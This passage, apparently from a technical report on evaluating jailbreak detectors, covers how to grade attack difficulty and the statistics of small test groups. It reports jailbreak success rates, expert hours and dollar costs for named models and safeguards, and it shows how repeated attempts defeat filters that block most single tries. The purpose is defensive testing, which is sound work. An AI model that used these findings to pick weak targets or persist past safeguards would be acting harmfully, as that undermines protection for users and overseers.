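Grading attacks by how many detectors miss them can create a difficulty gap where none exists. Suppose five detectors each miss 30% of attacks at random, so that no attack is harder than any other. If a tester labels an attack "hard" when at least three of the five miss it, 16% of attacks will be labeled hard. The average miss rate will be 64% on those attacks and 23% on the rest. If the tester instead grades the attacks for each detector using only the other four, the miss rate will be 30% in both groups.

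Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, is a more careful way to take difficulty from results. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker from the same table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the probability that a detector of ability a catches an attack of difficulty b is

1/(1 + e^(b − a))

When a and b are equal, the detector catches the attack half the time. That rate falls to 12% if the attack is two units harder and rises to 88% if it is two units easier.

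Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that such difficulty estimates are hard to interpret and depend heavily on which systems and tests were used to produce them. Adding ten detectors trained on Zulu to the sample would lower the estimated difficulty of Zulu jailbreaks, even though the jailbreaks themselves had not changed.

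The simplest form also assumes that the same attacks are hard for every detector. This was not true of the templated endings that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama 2. The simple filter caught the ones that the other detectors missed, so no single difficulty score could describe those attacks.

### Ratings made in advance

Zhou and colleagues avoid the dependence on other systems by rating what each question demands. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing AI tests. They call the resulting collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

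A system's results on ADeLe give it an ability level on each scale. If its levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to predict failures before a model answers.

One of the scales, called volume, covers a common way of making tests harder without requiring more skill. A question with ten easy additions takes no more mathematical skill than a question with one, but it is harder to get right if all ten answers must be correct. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent.

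ADeLe rates ordinary test questions, not attacks. A tester could write similar rubrics for the requests used to test a detector, rating, for instance, how much knowledge of chemistry or a rare language it takes to recognise a request as harmful. The requests could be rated before any detector ran. The ratings could still be wrong, especially if the language model doing the rating had the same weaknesses as the detector.

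### Number of techniques combined

Counting techniques is a much cruder measure of complexity, but testers can do it without a rubric. Waibl and colleagues did so with BET, a separate set of jailbreaks in the BELLS-O benchmark, which draws on a library of 148 ways to modify a request. They applied 843 single techniques and combinations to ten harmful requests and one harmless one. The table gives median rates for the 14 general-purpose models and five dedicated detectors:

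| Techniques combined | Attacks | General models: harmful flagged | General models: benign flagged | Dedicated detectors: harmful flagged | Dedicated detectors: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,410 | 85.3% | 2.8% | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Two | 3,835 | 88.6% | 5.6% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
| Three or more | 2,988 | 88.5% | 23.2% | 78.8% | 76.6% |

Detectors did not miss complex attacks more often than simple ones, and dedicated detectors missed them less often. But detectors also flagged harmless prompts more often when those prompts used more techniques. For dedicated detectors, the gap between the medians for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 7 points with one technique to 2 points with three or more. For general models, it fell from about 83 points to 65. The extra techniques apparently made every prompt look more suspicious, which raised the detection rate but made harmful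 and harmless prompts harder to tell apart.

Individual models varied a lot. With three or more techniques, GPT-5.4 flagged 5% of the harmless prompts and Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 39%, although both flagged about 2% or fewer with one technique.

These figures are rough because so many prompts share the same few requests. The researchers estimate that the 8,233 attacks therefore carry about as much information as 155 independent ones. All the harmless prompts contain the same sentence, so another sentence might have given quite different false-positive rates.

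### Number of attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. As with false matches in a face search, if each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that blocks 98% of attempts would therefore give little protection against someone who can keep trying for a few hours, because the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 86.7%.

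This calculation assumes that every harmful request has the same 2% success rate. Suppose instead that half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts now break 98.3% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or 49.2% overall. In the most uneven case, one request in 50 succeeds every time and the others never do:

| Attempts per request | Every request at 2% | Half at 0%, half at 4% | One in 50 at 100%, the rest at 0% |
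|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 16.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 49.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |

An average of 2% per attempt is therefore compatible with an attacker breaking anywhere from 2% to 86.7% of requests in 100 attempts. Only per-request results can show where in that range a system falls. They also show the developer what to fix, which would matter a great deal if the vulnerable requests were all about weapons.

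Those results require many attempts per request. A request that succeeds 4% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 66% of the time, so a tester who stopped at ten attempts would record most such requests as safe. After 100 attempts, fewer than 2% would still look safe.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare tests that allowed different numbers of attempts. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), the International AI Safety Report puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If every target were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be 6.7%. If every attempt succeeded against half the targets and none succeeded against the rest, it would be 50%.

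Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed, but an operator who suspends accounts after several flags may stop them from trying again.

### Expert hours and money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but had to develop a new attack for the second, which took more than seven hours to break.

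A single figure for expert time can hide a weak group, just as a pooled detection rate can. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers had put extra protection around a narrow set of requests. The five-hour figure alone would have overstated how hard the model was to break for other requests.

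Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and the UK AI Security Institute's attackers keep improving. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The shorter time doesn't show that its safeguards were weaker than those that had lasted seven hours, because the team had more experience by then and the topic was different. Neither figure applies to novices, who the institute expects would take far longer.

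Cost in dollars makes it easier to compare systems when the same automated tests run on each. In July 2026 the security nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

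| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Splitting the results by skill showed that expert guidance found about six times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok, and about 13 times as many on Gemini, with half as many attacks. The costs apply only to this set of publicly documented techniques, so an attacker with a new method might pay much less.

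The hours and dollars an attacker needs for a first success are known only after testing, so testers can't use them to sort attacks in advance. They can instead set time limits, such as one hour, one day and one week, and report the share of requests on which an attacker succeeded within each.

### How family and effort get mixed up

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested two attack families that had very different amounts of effort behind them. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna, one of the older chat models in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, and attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests, three times over. One family, an automated search, tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The other, in which a language model wrote the attacks, tried 24. The attack success rates were:

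| Safeguard | Automated search (720 candidates) | Attacker model (24 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for unusual characters | 74% | 24% |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 73% | 21% |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 75% | 21% |
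| Added instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The automated search had more than three times the attacker model's success rate against the undefended model, but it also had thirty times as many tries, so the success rates alone don't show which was more effective. If the attacker model's 24 candidates were independent attempts with the same chance on every request, 720 of them would have broken 99.9% of requests. If the attacker model had already broken every request it could, the extra candidates would have left its success rate at 22%. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, and Alotaibi and Ahmed draw no conclusion about the methods where the attacker model did worse.

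The guard model is the exception. The attacker model got past it more often than the search did, and with far fewer tries, so extra effort cannot explain the difference. Of the 64 attempts that at least one family got through the guard, 55 succeeded only with the attacker model and 6 only with the search. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the guard classified most of the search's prompts as jailbreaks but many of the attacker model's prompts as harmless.

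A test with the search alone would have suggested that the guard stops nearly all attacks and the other safeguards are almost useless. Against the attacker model, the guard did no better than the vote over altered copies and worse than the added instruction. Attack success was only slightly lower than with no safeguard, although this may understate the guard's effect because attacks on a safeguard started from the prompts found without one. The guard still has the lowest worst-family attack success rate of the seven, at 19%, but this is a lower bound on how often the attacker model can succeed, since more tries might have raised it.

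### Some requests are easier than others

Requests differ in difficulty too. Alotaibi and Ahmed graded each request's difficulty by how often attacks on it succeeded with no safeguard in place, so no detector's results affected the grades. They also fitted a model similar to those used in item response theory, with a strength for each safeguard and a difficulty for each request. Under the automated search, differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

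Accounting for difficulty changes how to interpret failures that several detectors share. Most of the overlap between safeguards' failures arose because the model readily complied with some requests, whichever safeguard was in use. Excluding the guard, the average correlation between two safeguards' failures was 0.585, which on its own would suggest shared blind spots, but it fell to 0.171 after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of each request.

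The grades apply only to a particular model and attack, though. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, difficulty explained about a third of the correlation instead of 71%. A tester who moves to a new model would need to grade the requests again.

Grading requests this way can also reveal detections that prevent little harm. On Llama 2, the probe of the middle layers blocked 48 of 100 attacks, but only one of those 48 had produced a harmful answer when no safeguard was in place.

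### Crossing family with difficulty

A tester should run every attack family on the same requests, with the same limits on effort, to separate the effect of family from that of difficulty. Waibl and colleagues met the first condition in their main jailbreak set, where almost every technique starts from the same 720 requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave both families the same goal and the same rules for what counted as getting past a safeguard. They could not make the number of candidates equal between the families, so they published it.

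A tester who can match the number of attempts should also record the attempt on which each request first gave way. One run of 100 attempts then supplies the results for every smaller limit. For example, suppose that in family A half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the rest never do, while in family B a tenth of requests succeed every time and the rest never do:

| Requests broken within | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
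|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| Family B | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Family B is more dangerous when attackers try only once, but family A overtakes it when they persist. A tester who tried A once and B a hundred times would wrongly conclude that B was always worse. The report should also give the cost per attempt, which may be a cent in one family and $50 in another.

Adding request difficulty to this table takes more data, since five attack families and three difficulty grades make 15 cells to fill. The attempt limits need no extra data because they all come from the same run. The grades should come from the undefended model or a rubric, not from the detectors under test.

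Some cells will have no figure, and the report should state why:

| Why there is no figure | What to report |
|---|---|
| The combination cannot exist, such as a one-technique attack in a family that needs two | Not applicable |
| Nobody ran the test | Not tested |
| The tester could not produce usable cases | How many cases the tester tried to make, and how many were usable |
| The attacks ran and none succeeded | None found, with the number of attempts or the money spent |

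Waibl and colleagues left out 74 of their 720 translations into rare languages because they failed a quality check even after five tries. The requests behind them were probably harder to translate than the rest, so the remaining translations may not represent the whole set.

When testers run attacks and none succeeds, reporting only a zero suggests that the system cannot be broken. With all seven safeguards in place, none of 300 attacks on Llama 2 succeeded, and Alotaibi and Ahmed describe this as no successful attack found within the stated search budget, so readers can see how hard the testers tried. FAR.AI gives the testers' effort in dollars, as "more than $14,200".

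Averages used to compare attack families should include only the difficulty levels tested in every family. Suppose a detector catches 95% of easy attacks and 50% of hard ones in family A, and 90% of easy attacks in family B, where no hard ones were tested. The averages are 72.5% for A and 90% for B, so the detector seems much better on B, even though it is better on A for easy attacks, the only level tested in both.

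## Statistical methods for groups with few cases

Dividing a test by family and difficulty leaves few cases in each cell, so chance can explain much of what a breakdown shows. In the example with five attack families, the detector caught one of the ten attacks in family 5. It might have caught none or three of another ten attacks of the same kind.

### What one detection in ten can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The true rate here is the share the detector would catch of an unlimited supply of attacks from the same source. For rates in small groups, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, the interval runs between the two values of

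(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For one detection in ten attacks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%. It contains every possible true rate for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the observed rate. At a true rate of 40.4%, the standard error for ten attacks is √(0.404 × 0.596/10), or 15.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 30.4 points, the distance from 40.4% down to the observed 10%. Over many tests, such intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

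The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give −9% to 29%, and no detection rate can be negative.

Ten attacks are enough to show that family 5 is a weakness. The interval for family 4, where the detector caught 36 of 40, runs from 77% to 96%, far above the interval for family 5. The detector's catch rate on family 5 is still uncertain. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 points either way takes about 96 cases, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 384.

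The interval accounts only for random variation in which attacks were sampled. If all ten attacks came from one published collection, the interval applies only to attacks like those in the collection, and an attacker may use a different kind.

### When a detector misses nothing

A cell with no misses may look safe, but a small one proves little. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

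m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

For ten attacks without a miss, m is 26%. To put the miss rate below 5%, a tester needs 59 attacks without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is still 5.1%. A breakdown of five families at three difficulty levels has 15 cells, so it needs 885 attacks:

| To put the miss rate below | Attacks per cell, with no misses | Attacks for 15 cells |
|---|---|---|
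| 10% | 29 | 435 |
| 5% | 59 | 885 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,485 |

These are minimums, and they suffice only if the detector is nearly perfect. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 59 attacks in a cell only 30% of the time. Even one that misses one attack in 1,000 would catch all 885 only 41% of the time. To allow one miss per cell and still show that the miss rate is below 5%, a tester needs 93 attacks per cell, or 1,395 in total.

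### Comparing many cells at once

The more cells a tester compares, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. Suppose a detector is equally good in 20 cells, and the tester checks each one with a statistical test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests has to meet a level of 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction gives the same guarantee and finds more real differences. It uses the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no difference, and sorts them from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping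 at the first that fails. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, only the first passes the Bonferroni correction, which uses a limit of 0.0125 for all four. The second also passes under Holm–Bonferroni, because its limit is 0.0167.

Corrections make real gaps harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 90%, an evaluation needs roughly 200 attacks per family at the 5% significance level and roughly 370 at the corrected level of 0.25%. The plan with 885 attacks also needs a correction, because it gives 95% confidence about each cell separately. For 95% confidence about all 15 cells together, the Bonferroni correction requires 112 attacks per cell with no misses, or 1,680 in total.

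*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a free toolbox that automates these steps for medical imaging models. The toolbox calculates Wilson intervals for rates, applies Holm's correction and leaves out groups below a size the user chooses. Comparing every pair among 20 groups would take 190 tests, so it compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute. For women under 25, the comparison group is men aged 25 or over. This takes 20 tests, but a gap could come from gender, age or both.

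Sutariya and Petersen tried the toolbox on two models. The first classified skin lesions. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups, but its AUROC did not differ significantly. The second read chest X-rays and was tested on 1,757 images. The share of people with a disease whom it wrongly cleared differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC again did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using the same threshold for every group led to different error rates.

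A non-significant result does not show that two groups are equal. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found no significant differences in miss rates between groups of diabetes patients. The intervals were very wide, so they concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

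The worst result among many groups is partly due to bad luck. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 90% in each of 15 groups, and a tester runs 20 attacks per group. The lowest observed rate will average 77%, even though the true rates are equal. With 200 attacks per group, it would average about 86%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects most figures that summarise gaps between groups, including the largest gap and the largest deviation from the mean. All of them tend to overstate the true differences, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the size of the error has an exact formula:

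expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with 15 cells, the true variance between cells is zero and the sampling variance is 0.9 × 0.1/20, or 0.0045. The tester would therefore typically measure a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between cells whose true rates are identical.

Subtracting the average sampling variance corrects the estimate. If the tester calculates the interval by bootstrapping (redrawing cases at random from the test data many times), a second correction is necessary because every redraw adds chance variation. When Lum and colleagues tested census data, the usual summary figures showed significant gaps between groups, but the gaps were no longer significant after both corrections. They warn that unnecessary attempts to fix a gap can make a model worse for everyone. They also object to dropping small groups, because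 this would exclude people who may already be marginalised.

The group with the worst result is often one of the smallest. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, across 158 patient groups chosen in advance. It scored each group by how much the models' AUROCs differed and how many of its patients died. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, 0.307, but there were only 581 of them, too few for a reliable conclusion. The score for all 3,386 cardiac patients was 0.193, with a much narrower interval. After correction for multiple comparisons, no group met the study's full rule for high priority.

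Adu Bonsu's ranking had almost no correlation (0.032) with the size of the models' disagreement in a separate set of patients. Three-quarters of the groups defined by one attribute had enough patients for the test, but none of those defined by three attributes did. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real disagreement, the method still reported disagreement 61% of the time. These results concern disagreement between models, not detection rates, but detection rates are probably also unreliable in small groups.

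Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for family 5, though. If every family's true detection rate were 50%, the chance of catching at most one of ten attacks would be about 1% for any given family and about 5% for at least one of the five. When a result is less extreme, the tester can run new attacks from the worst-looking family and report their detection rate separately. The new attacks played no part in choosing the family, so their rate doesn't have the same bias.

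### Near-duplicate prompts

All these calculations treat each attack as a separate piece of evidence, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. If a detector misses one prompt, it will probably miss another that differs by a few words. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a standard correction, the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. Dividing the number of prompts by D gives the effective sample size. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, D is 1.9, so 59 attacks give an effective sample size of about 31. If the detector missed none of them, the highest miss rate compatible with that result would be about 9% instead of 5%. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, D is 3.4. These figures are approximate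 because the design effect corrects a variance and does not describe the exact distribution of results.

When many prompts share a template, even a small correlation between their results can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Waibl and colleagues made 8,233 combined jailbreaks from ten requests and estimated that these were equivalent to about 155 independent attacks, which implies a design effect of about 53. A correlation of about 0.06 would be enough to produce a design effect that large.

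Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent, so counting each as a separate case can make the standard error too small. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, Miller showed in 2024 that standard errors can more than triple after accounting for repeated sampling of the same question. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having one-ninth as many cases.

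The meaning of a rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or answers. In the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of those prompts, this happened in about half of the sampled answers. "What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove" points out that readers cannot work out the share of all answers that were harmful, which is what users would experience.

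An equivalent problem arises with data from people when one speaker contributes several recordings. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the speech recognition data of Koenecke and colleagues, in which 4,282 audio clips came from only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, the combination of race and gender seemed to matter beyond the separate effects of each. When they averaged the results for each speaker first, the intervals became much wider and the evidence for an extra effect disappeared, though the separate effects of race and gender remained.

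### Rates that jump or have no value

In small groups, a rate can take only a few values, so one extra case can change whether a system meets a requirement. Suppose a buyer requires a detection rate of at least 90%, and the detector's true rate is 92%. If an attack family has nine attacks, the detector must catch all nine to pass, which happens 47% of the time. Adding a tenth attack lets it miss one and still pass, which raises its chance of passing to 81%.

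Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, studied this effect for 21 measures. They counted the ways to divide n cases among detections, misses, false alarms and correct passes. There are only 286 ways for 10 cases and 176,851 for 100. When there are few cases, a measure therefore moves in large steps, and its distribution can shift noticeably with each added case.

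The detection rate is undefined if a group contains no attacks, and precision is undefined if the detector flagged nothing in it. An evaluator who silently replaces an undefined value with zero, or leaves it out of an average, can make a group look much worse or better than the evidence warrants.

To compare groups of different sizes, Briscoe and colleagues propose estimating how a reference group would have scored with the same number of cases. In their example, the reference rate is 75%, and a group of 100 scores 80%. About 90% of samples of 100 from the reference group would score 80% or lower, so the difference could easily be chance. For family 5, the reference group is the other four families, with 471 of 490 attacks caught, or 96%. At that rate, the chance of catching at most one of ten attacks is far below one in a billion.

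### Borrowing strength from other groups

If extreme results in small groups are partly chance, an estimate closer to the other groups' results will often be more accurate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Survey researchers developed it to estimate figures such as income in small towns where they had interviewed few people. The standard version, the Fay–Herriot model, combines a group's own rate with a prediction from the other groups:

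smoothed rate = γ × observed rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

The sampling variance d measures how much the observed rate varies by chance, and σ² measures how much true rates vary around the prediction. For example, suppose the predicted rate is 80%, σ is 10 points and a group's observed rate is 60%. With ten cases, d is 0.024 and γ is 0.29, so the smoothed rate is 74%. With 200 cases, γ is 0.89 and the smoothed rate is 62%.

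Fogliato and colleagues tested a method of this kind on language models' accuracy by topic, repeatedly drawing small samples from large question sets. The method's average squared error was about 30% lower than that of the observed rates. When every topic had the same number of questions, the typical reduction was 19% with 10 questions per topic, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50.

Briscoe and colleagues use a simpler kind of smoothing, adding a few imaginary cases to each small group. They divide these cases among detections, misses and other results in the same proportions as in a reference group. This reduced the error for all 15 measures they tested on data about reoffending and income. They recommend adding 5 to 20 imaginary cases and using a reference group with at least 100 real ones.

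### Regression across intersectional groups

Herlihy and colleagues divided a sample of 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. The sample included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were 80 or older, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 cases.

The method uses lasso regression, which fits an adjustment for each attribute but penalises large adjustments, so many stay at zero. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on results for other women, other Hispanic people and other people over 80. The model can also include a separate adjustment for each of the 32 groups, and uses information such as earlier hospital visits. The researchers choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

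Across 20 samples, the estimates were much closer to the true rates than the observed rates were, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rates about as often as they should. Two older shrinkage methods performed about as well, but they have no ready way to calculate intervals.

### Correcting cheap grades with a few human ones

Evaluators may have plenty of cases but too little money for people to grade them all. A language model can grade every case cheaply, though it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human grades to correct the automatic ones:

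estimate = average automatic grade over all cases + average of (human grade − automatic grade) over the cases that people graded

Suppose an evaluator wants the success rate of 1,000 attacks from one family, and an automatic grader marks 30% as successful. People check a random 50, of which the grader marked 16 as successful. They agree with 10 of those 16 and with the grader's verdict on the other 34. The average correction is −6/50, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 18%.

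The human grades alone would give an estimate of 20%, with a margin of about 11 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 9 points, which would require about 76 human grades without the automatic ones. The gain depends on how well the automatic grades predict the human ones. A poor automatic grader can make the combined estimate less accurate than the human grades alone, because the corrections vary so much. A tuned version avoids most of this risk by giving the automatic grades less weight when they predict the human grades badly.

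### Combining the methods

Kawano and colleagues combine the two ideas by calculating a tuned estimate for each group and then shrinking it with the Fay–Herriot model. An extended version shrinks each group's estimate most strongly towards those of related groups, such as other task types from the same benchmark. They tested both versions on two datasets with a known result for every case, so they could draw repeated samples and compare the estimates with the true values.

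The first dataset consisted of 9,324 questions of 34 types, answered by Microsoft's language model phi-4. A 10% sample gave about 27 questions per type. Instead of an automatic grader, the researchers used other models' results on the same questions. The table shows the typical error in points of accuracy, first with the answers of one small general-purpose model and then with the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered each question correctly:

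| Method | With one small model's answers | With earlier models' success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version, then shrinkage | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, using related task types | 7.0 | 5.9 |

The lowest error, 5.9 points, is close to the 5.6 points that observed rates achieve with twice as many questions. Shrinkage towards a plain average reduced the error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. Most of the gain came from good information about which task types were hard. Every method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time.

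The second dataset had 68,371 answers from 21 language models, which users had rated from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues divided the answers into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. GPT-5-nano predicted every rating for about six dollars. With a 10% sample, the typical error was 2.5 points for observed averages and 1.5 for shrinkage that used both the predicted ratings and facts about each answer, such as its length. Observed averages from a 20% sample had an error of 1.7, so shrinkage reduced the error more than doubling the number of human ratings did. The shrinkage intervals contained the true averages 94% of the time.

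Using related groups improved Kawano and colleagues' estimates when they had only GPT-5-nano's predictions, but made the estimates worse once they added the facts about each answer. An evaluator therefore can't know in advance which version will be best. They choose by cross-validation, correcting for chance error in the held-out part of the sample. Over 100 samples, this method overestimated the remaining error by 7%, while the alternatives overestimated it by a factor of 2.6 to 4.

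If all the sampled cases in a group have the same result, the estimated sampling variance is zero, and the researchers drop that group from the comparison for that sample. This was rare in their data, with fewer than one group per sample on average. It matters for detectors, though, because a good detector may have no misses in many cells and may miss everything in an attack family it handles badly.

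### When the sample is not random

None of these methods corrects for biased sampling. Kawano and colleagues showed this with the rated answers by making those that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as those they had preferred. Users had given the preferred answers an average of 82 points and the rejected ones 54, so the estimates were too low. A larger sample narrowed the intervals around the wrong value without reducing the bias, and those intervals contained the true average much less often than 95% of the time.

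Prediction-powered inference did not help because the graded answers no longer represented the ungraded ones. GPT-5-nano's predictions differed by only about 5 points between preferred and rejected answers, so they contained little information about what had gone wrong.

Reviewers of deployed systems face the same problem if they mainly see conversations that users complained about or a detector flagged. Kawano and colleagues recommend giving every case a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances can differ, so an evaluator can sample extra cases from small groups and adjust for this later.

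### How shrinkage can hide a failing family

A serious objection to shrinkage is that it can pull a family that really is failing towards the average. The ten attacks in family 5 show how much can depend on σ. The detector caught 10%, and the average rate for the other four families was about 95%. With 95% as the predicted rate, the Fay–Herriot formula gives:

| Assumed spread of true rates (σ) | Weight on family 5's own result (γ) | Smoothed detection rate |
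|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0.95 | 15% |
| 20 points | 0.82 | 26% |
| 10 points | 0.53 | 50% |
| 5 points | 0.22 | 77% |
| 2 points | 0.04 | 91% |

Estimating σ from all five families gives about 38 points, because family 5 is so different from the others. The model would then shrink family 5's rate towards the average of all five, giving a smoothed rate of about 14%, and the failure would still be visible. But if family 5 were one of 50 families, and the other 49 had true rates within a few points of 95%, the estimated σ would be about 12 points. The smoothed rate would then be about 41%, just above the top of the Wilson interval. Smoothing is therefore more likely to hide a single failure when a detector does well on many other families.

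Briscoe and colleagues' method would have a similar effect. Adding ten imaginary attacks with the other families' detection rate of 96% would raise family 5's rate from 10% to 53%. They advise using the method only when the reference group is informative about the small group. Family 5's detection rate is 86 points below that of the other families. In the hardest case they examined, Black defendants in the COMPAS data, results differed from those of other defendants by at most 11 points in any entry of the table.

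Fogliato and colleagues accept much of the objection. Their method reduces the average error over all groups, and they warn that this is the wrong goal for someone interested in only some groups. Their intervals also guarantee coverage only on average across groups, so even if 95% of them contain the true rates, the failing family may be among the other 5%.

The separate adjustment for each group is a partial safeguard in Herlihy and colleagues' model. It lets the model reproduce a group's observed rate if the evidence is strong enough, and the estimates approach the true rates as every group grows. With few cases, the penalty can still pull an extreme group's estimate towards the rest. In the speech data, it moved the estimates for Black men, who had the highest error rate, and white women, who had the lowest, towards the middle.

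Kawano and colleagues shrink each group's estimate towards a prediction for that group instead of one average, so the estimate for a family predicted to be difficult would not move up to 95%. They check the result by cross-validation, but their score averages the error over all groups, and in the study of rated answers it gives more weight to groups with more traffic. A method could therefore score well even if its estimate for one small family were badly wrong.

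More data weakens the objection, because the weight on a family's own result grows with each case. If the detector caught 10 of 100 attacks in family 5, the smoothed rate for a σ of 10 points would be 17% instead of 50%. A tester can often generate another 90 attacks with little effort, which seems a better response to a suspicious result than smoothing. A hospital with six older Hispanic women in its data can't generate more patients, so smoothing is more useful there. In either case, publishing the observed count beside the smoothed rate would let readers see how much smoothing had changed the result. The unsmoothed interval of 2% to 40% from the original 10 attacks is a safer guide for deciding whether the detector can stop family 5.

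## Searching for failing groups that no one named in advance

A system can fail on a group that nobody thought to label, and careful statistical analysis of the known groups won't reveal the failure. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance.

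Their main example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist who looked through the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and split the results:

| | AUROC | Share of the model's flags that were correct |
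|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |
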